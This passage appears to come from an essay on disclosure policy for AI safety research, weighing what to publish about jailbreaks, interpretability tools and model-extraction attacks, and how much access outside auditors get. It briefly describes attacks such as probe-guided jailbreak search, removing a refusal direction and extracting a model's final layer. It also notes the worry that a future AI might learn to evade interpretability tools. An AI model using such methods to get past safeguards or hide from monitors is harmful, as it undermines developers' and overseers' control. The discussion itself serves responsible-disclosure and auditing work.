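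Some arguments for secrecy are based on the worry that interpretability might help companies build more capable AI faster than it helps anyone make AI safe, which has little to do with misuse. *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, addresses this worry. Its "defender" is someone trying to keep AI under control, and the opposing risk is faster growth in capabilities, so the title can mislead readers looking for evidence about jailbreaks.

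Hobbhahn draws an analogy with biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous in order to study it creates a definite threat and might not lead to a vaccine, while developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without creating a new threat. He thinks interpretability is usually more like developing the vaccine. A tool that reveals a dangerous tendency in a model helps with safety immediately, but someone who wants a more capable model must still work out how to improve it. Developers can also improve capabilities by trial and error, whereas he doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe in the long run without understanding it in detail.

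Hobbhahn allows for exceptions and suggests sharing risky results with a select group, or keeping some research private by default. Others in the field have also proposed sharing work with a few trusted people first if it has a high potential to advance capabilities, and publishing the rest. But it is hard to tell which work has that potential. Hobbhahn's example is Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Hobbhahn supported its publication but saw some chance that it would eventually help people train models faster. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least because it concerned toy models far from the frontier.

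A single secrecy rule would handle some findings badly, because misuse risks and capabilities risks call for keeping information from different people. The obvious precaution against misuse is to tell the developer first, but the developer may be the reader to worry about when a finding could advance capabilities. The refusal direction is mainly a misuse risk, since removing it makes a model more compliant without making it more capable. An explanation of how networks learn faster could be mainly a capabilities risk, of great interest to AI companies but no use to someone writing a jailbreak.

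A third worry is that AI systems will learn from published research. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay proposed keeping interpretability tools off the internet, because a future AI trained on internet data might learn how to manipulate the tools. Barez and colleagues also think sufficiently capable models might learn to hide information from published methods. Keeping tools private would reduce this risk, but it would also stop outsiders from finding out that a tool doesn't work.

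### What to release, and when

Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish basic insights, detailed results, code, data, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. An insight mainly helps skilled attackers who could almost have found it themselves, while code helps people who couldn't have written it. Withholding the code therefore excludes many low-skilled attackers, though often only until someone else writes it.

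Maple and colleagues published mostly aggregate results from their jailbreak benchmark. They gave each model an overall grade and reported success rates for broad types of attack, averaged across models. They withheld the exact prompts, templates and code, and didn't disclose which specific attacks they used. Since nobody can recall a published result, they treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They also recommend considering how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch it. They note that nobody can centrally patch open-weight models.

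Withholding a benchmark's prompts also helps prevent developers from training a model to refuse those specific prompts, which would raise its score without making it much safer. For the same reason, Maple and colleagues withheld the details of the automated judge, though they published its error rates.

Besides withholding some information to prevent misuse, they withheld each model's results for individual hazards because the judge made too many mistakes to support such detailed claims. Child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to abuse would find each model's results on child sexual exploitation valuable, and they expect to publish those once they can give margins of error. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect to keep publishing only averages across all the models.

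Most readers can't check the work, because Maple and colleagues reserve the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. An MLCommons member organisation had reviewed the attack code by the time of publication, which is useful but less independent than a review from outside MLCommons.

Withholding details until a fix is ready works best when there is a specific fault to repair. After Carlini and colleagues reported that they could extract a model's final layer, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. Ahmed and colleagues gave companies 90 days' notice of their method for extracting books. A deadline like this prevents a company from delaying publication forever, but it doesn't guarantee a fix, and the method still worked on some systems when the 90 days ended.

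Researchers who find a jailbreak may also struggle to report it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to report one to several companies. OpenAI's support staff thanked the researchers and passed the report to the responsible teams. Another company gave no meaningful feedback, and the researchers found no other way to report a jailbreak, so they wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic papers, one of whom answered. The paper points out that developers rarely offer explicit rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks don't receive CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws. Without a shared catalogue of jailbreaks, a small developer may never hear about a weakness that a larger one has already fixed.

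### How authors justify release

Collu and colleagues used refusal probes to guide a search for jailbreaks, and their ethics statement contains several common arguments for publication. They write that their method builds on existing jailbreaks, that defenders need to know about weaknesses, and that they left out "unnecessary operational details". They also did not release the harmful answers their attacks produced.

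The first argument is about what attackers already know. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify publishing a paper by saying that it adds only a little to earlier work, or that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, a series of small steps can add up to a large one. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for work that others might publish later, but too strict for methods that are already public, because no decision by the next group can make them secret again. A new paper on those methods should be judged by what it adds.

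Here the ethics statement is in some tension with the rest of the paper. In the abstract, Collu and colleagues emphasise how much time their method saves in each round of the search, while in the ethics statement they emphasise that it isn't an entirely new kind of attack. Researchers often face this problem, since they have to persuade reviewers that a result is an important advance and everyone else that it won't help criminals much. Collu and colleagues could have pointed out in the ethics statement that reversing the probe's score had little effect on the success rate for the two smaller models, which they report among the paper's limitations.

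The promise to limit operational details is also hard to reconcile with the introduction, which links to a GitHub repository with the code and data. Working code would be more useful to someone who wanted to repeat the attack than the harmful answers the researchers withheld. It would also help defenders reproduce the experiment and test new safeguards against the attack. The researchers don't weigh these uses against each other in their statement.

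The paper also does not mention notifying Meta or Alibaba, whose models the researchers attacked. Notice could not have protected copies that people had already downloaded, but it might have helped the companies train the next version. Collu and colleagues do say that future defences could use their findings to detect jailbreaks from activations. That is plausible, given the probes that companies already use, but the researchers did not build or test such a defence.

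Other researchers have made different choices about what to publish. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how chatbots' safeguards hold up over long conversations, leaves out the exact prompts that worked and offers them to researchers on request. Its author did not notify the chatbot companies, reasoning that the general tactics were already well known. *REPRO* (2026), which presents a program for finding jailbreaks automatically, releases the program and its starting prompts but not the full collection of attacks, which affected companies can request. Since anyone can use the program to generate a new collection, withholding the old one mostly means that an attacker needs more time and computing power.

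All these decisions rest on researchers' own estimates of the risk. Readers could judge the decisions more easily if each paper briefly compared how well an attacker does with and without its findings, and reported which developers could fix the weakness and whether they have had a chance to do so.

### Access for outside auditors

Auditors can give a company some of the scrutiny of publication without informing attackers. In the model above, an auditor who reports a weakness privately can raise the share of use that is fixed while attackers' success rate stays the same. But an auditor needs more than the public interface to examine a latent space. For example, testing an erased concept with SAE-Audit requires activations from both the original image generator and the edited one.

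*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. It cites the US and UK government institutes (CAISI and the AI Security Institute) and pilot projects by the non-profits METR and Apollo Research as examples of deeper outside access. Testers can also be short of time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

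The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information about the model, which might be enough for a minor update. At the middle level, they also get limited access to internals, such as some activations or output probabilities. At the highest, they get full white-box access, which Charnock and colleagues think suits models with a large jump in capabilities, or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

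They expect deeper access to make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability or overestimate one. Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator who studies a company's safety classifiers learns about weaknesses, and that information would help attackers if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that are routine in other industries. Evaluators can use temporary accounts that give them only the access their work requires, and the company can log everything they do. With structured access, an evaluator sends an analysis to the company's computers and gets back the results without holding a copy of the weights. Someone who broke into the evaluator's computers could steal the results but not the model. These precautions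 take staff time, and some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for regular use on large models.

Confidentiality agreements stop an auditor from revealing a weakness to attackers, but they can also stop the auditor from telling the public that a company has ignored the weakness. An agreement could let the auditor publish a general warning after a fixed period, as security researchers often do, while keeping the details of the attack private.

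A company can also give its auditors more access than it gives the public. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can measure more precisely using the probabilities behind a model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of information to recover part of a private model. A company can block that attack without making the audit less precise by removing these probabilities from the public interface and keeping them in a monitored one for auditors.
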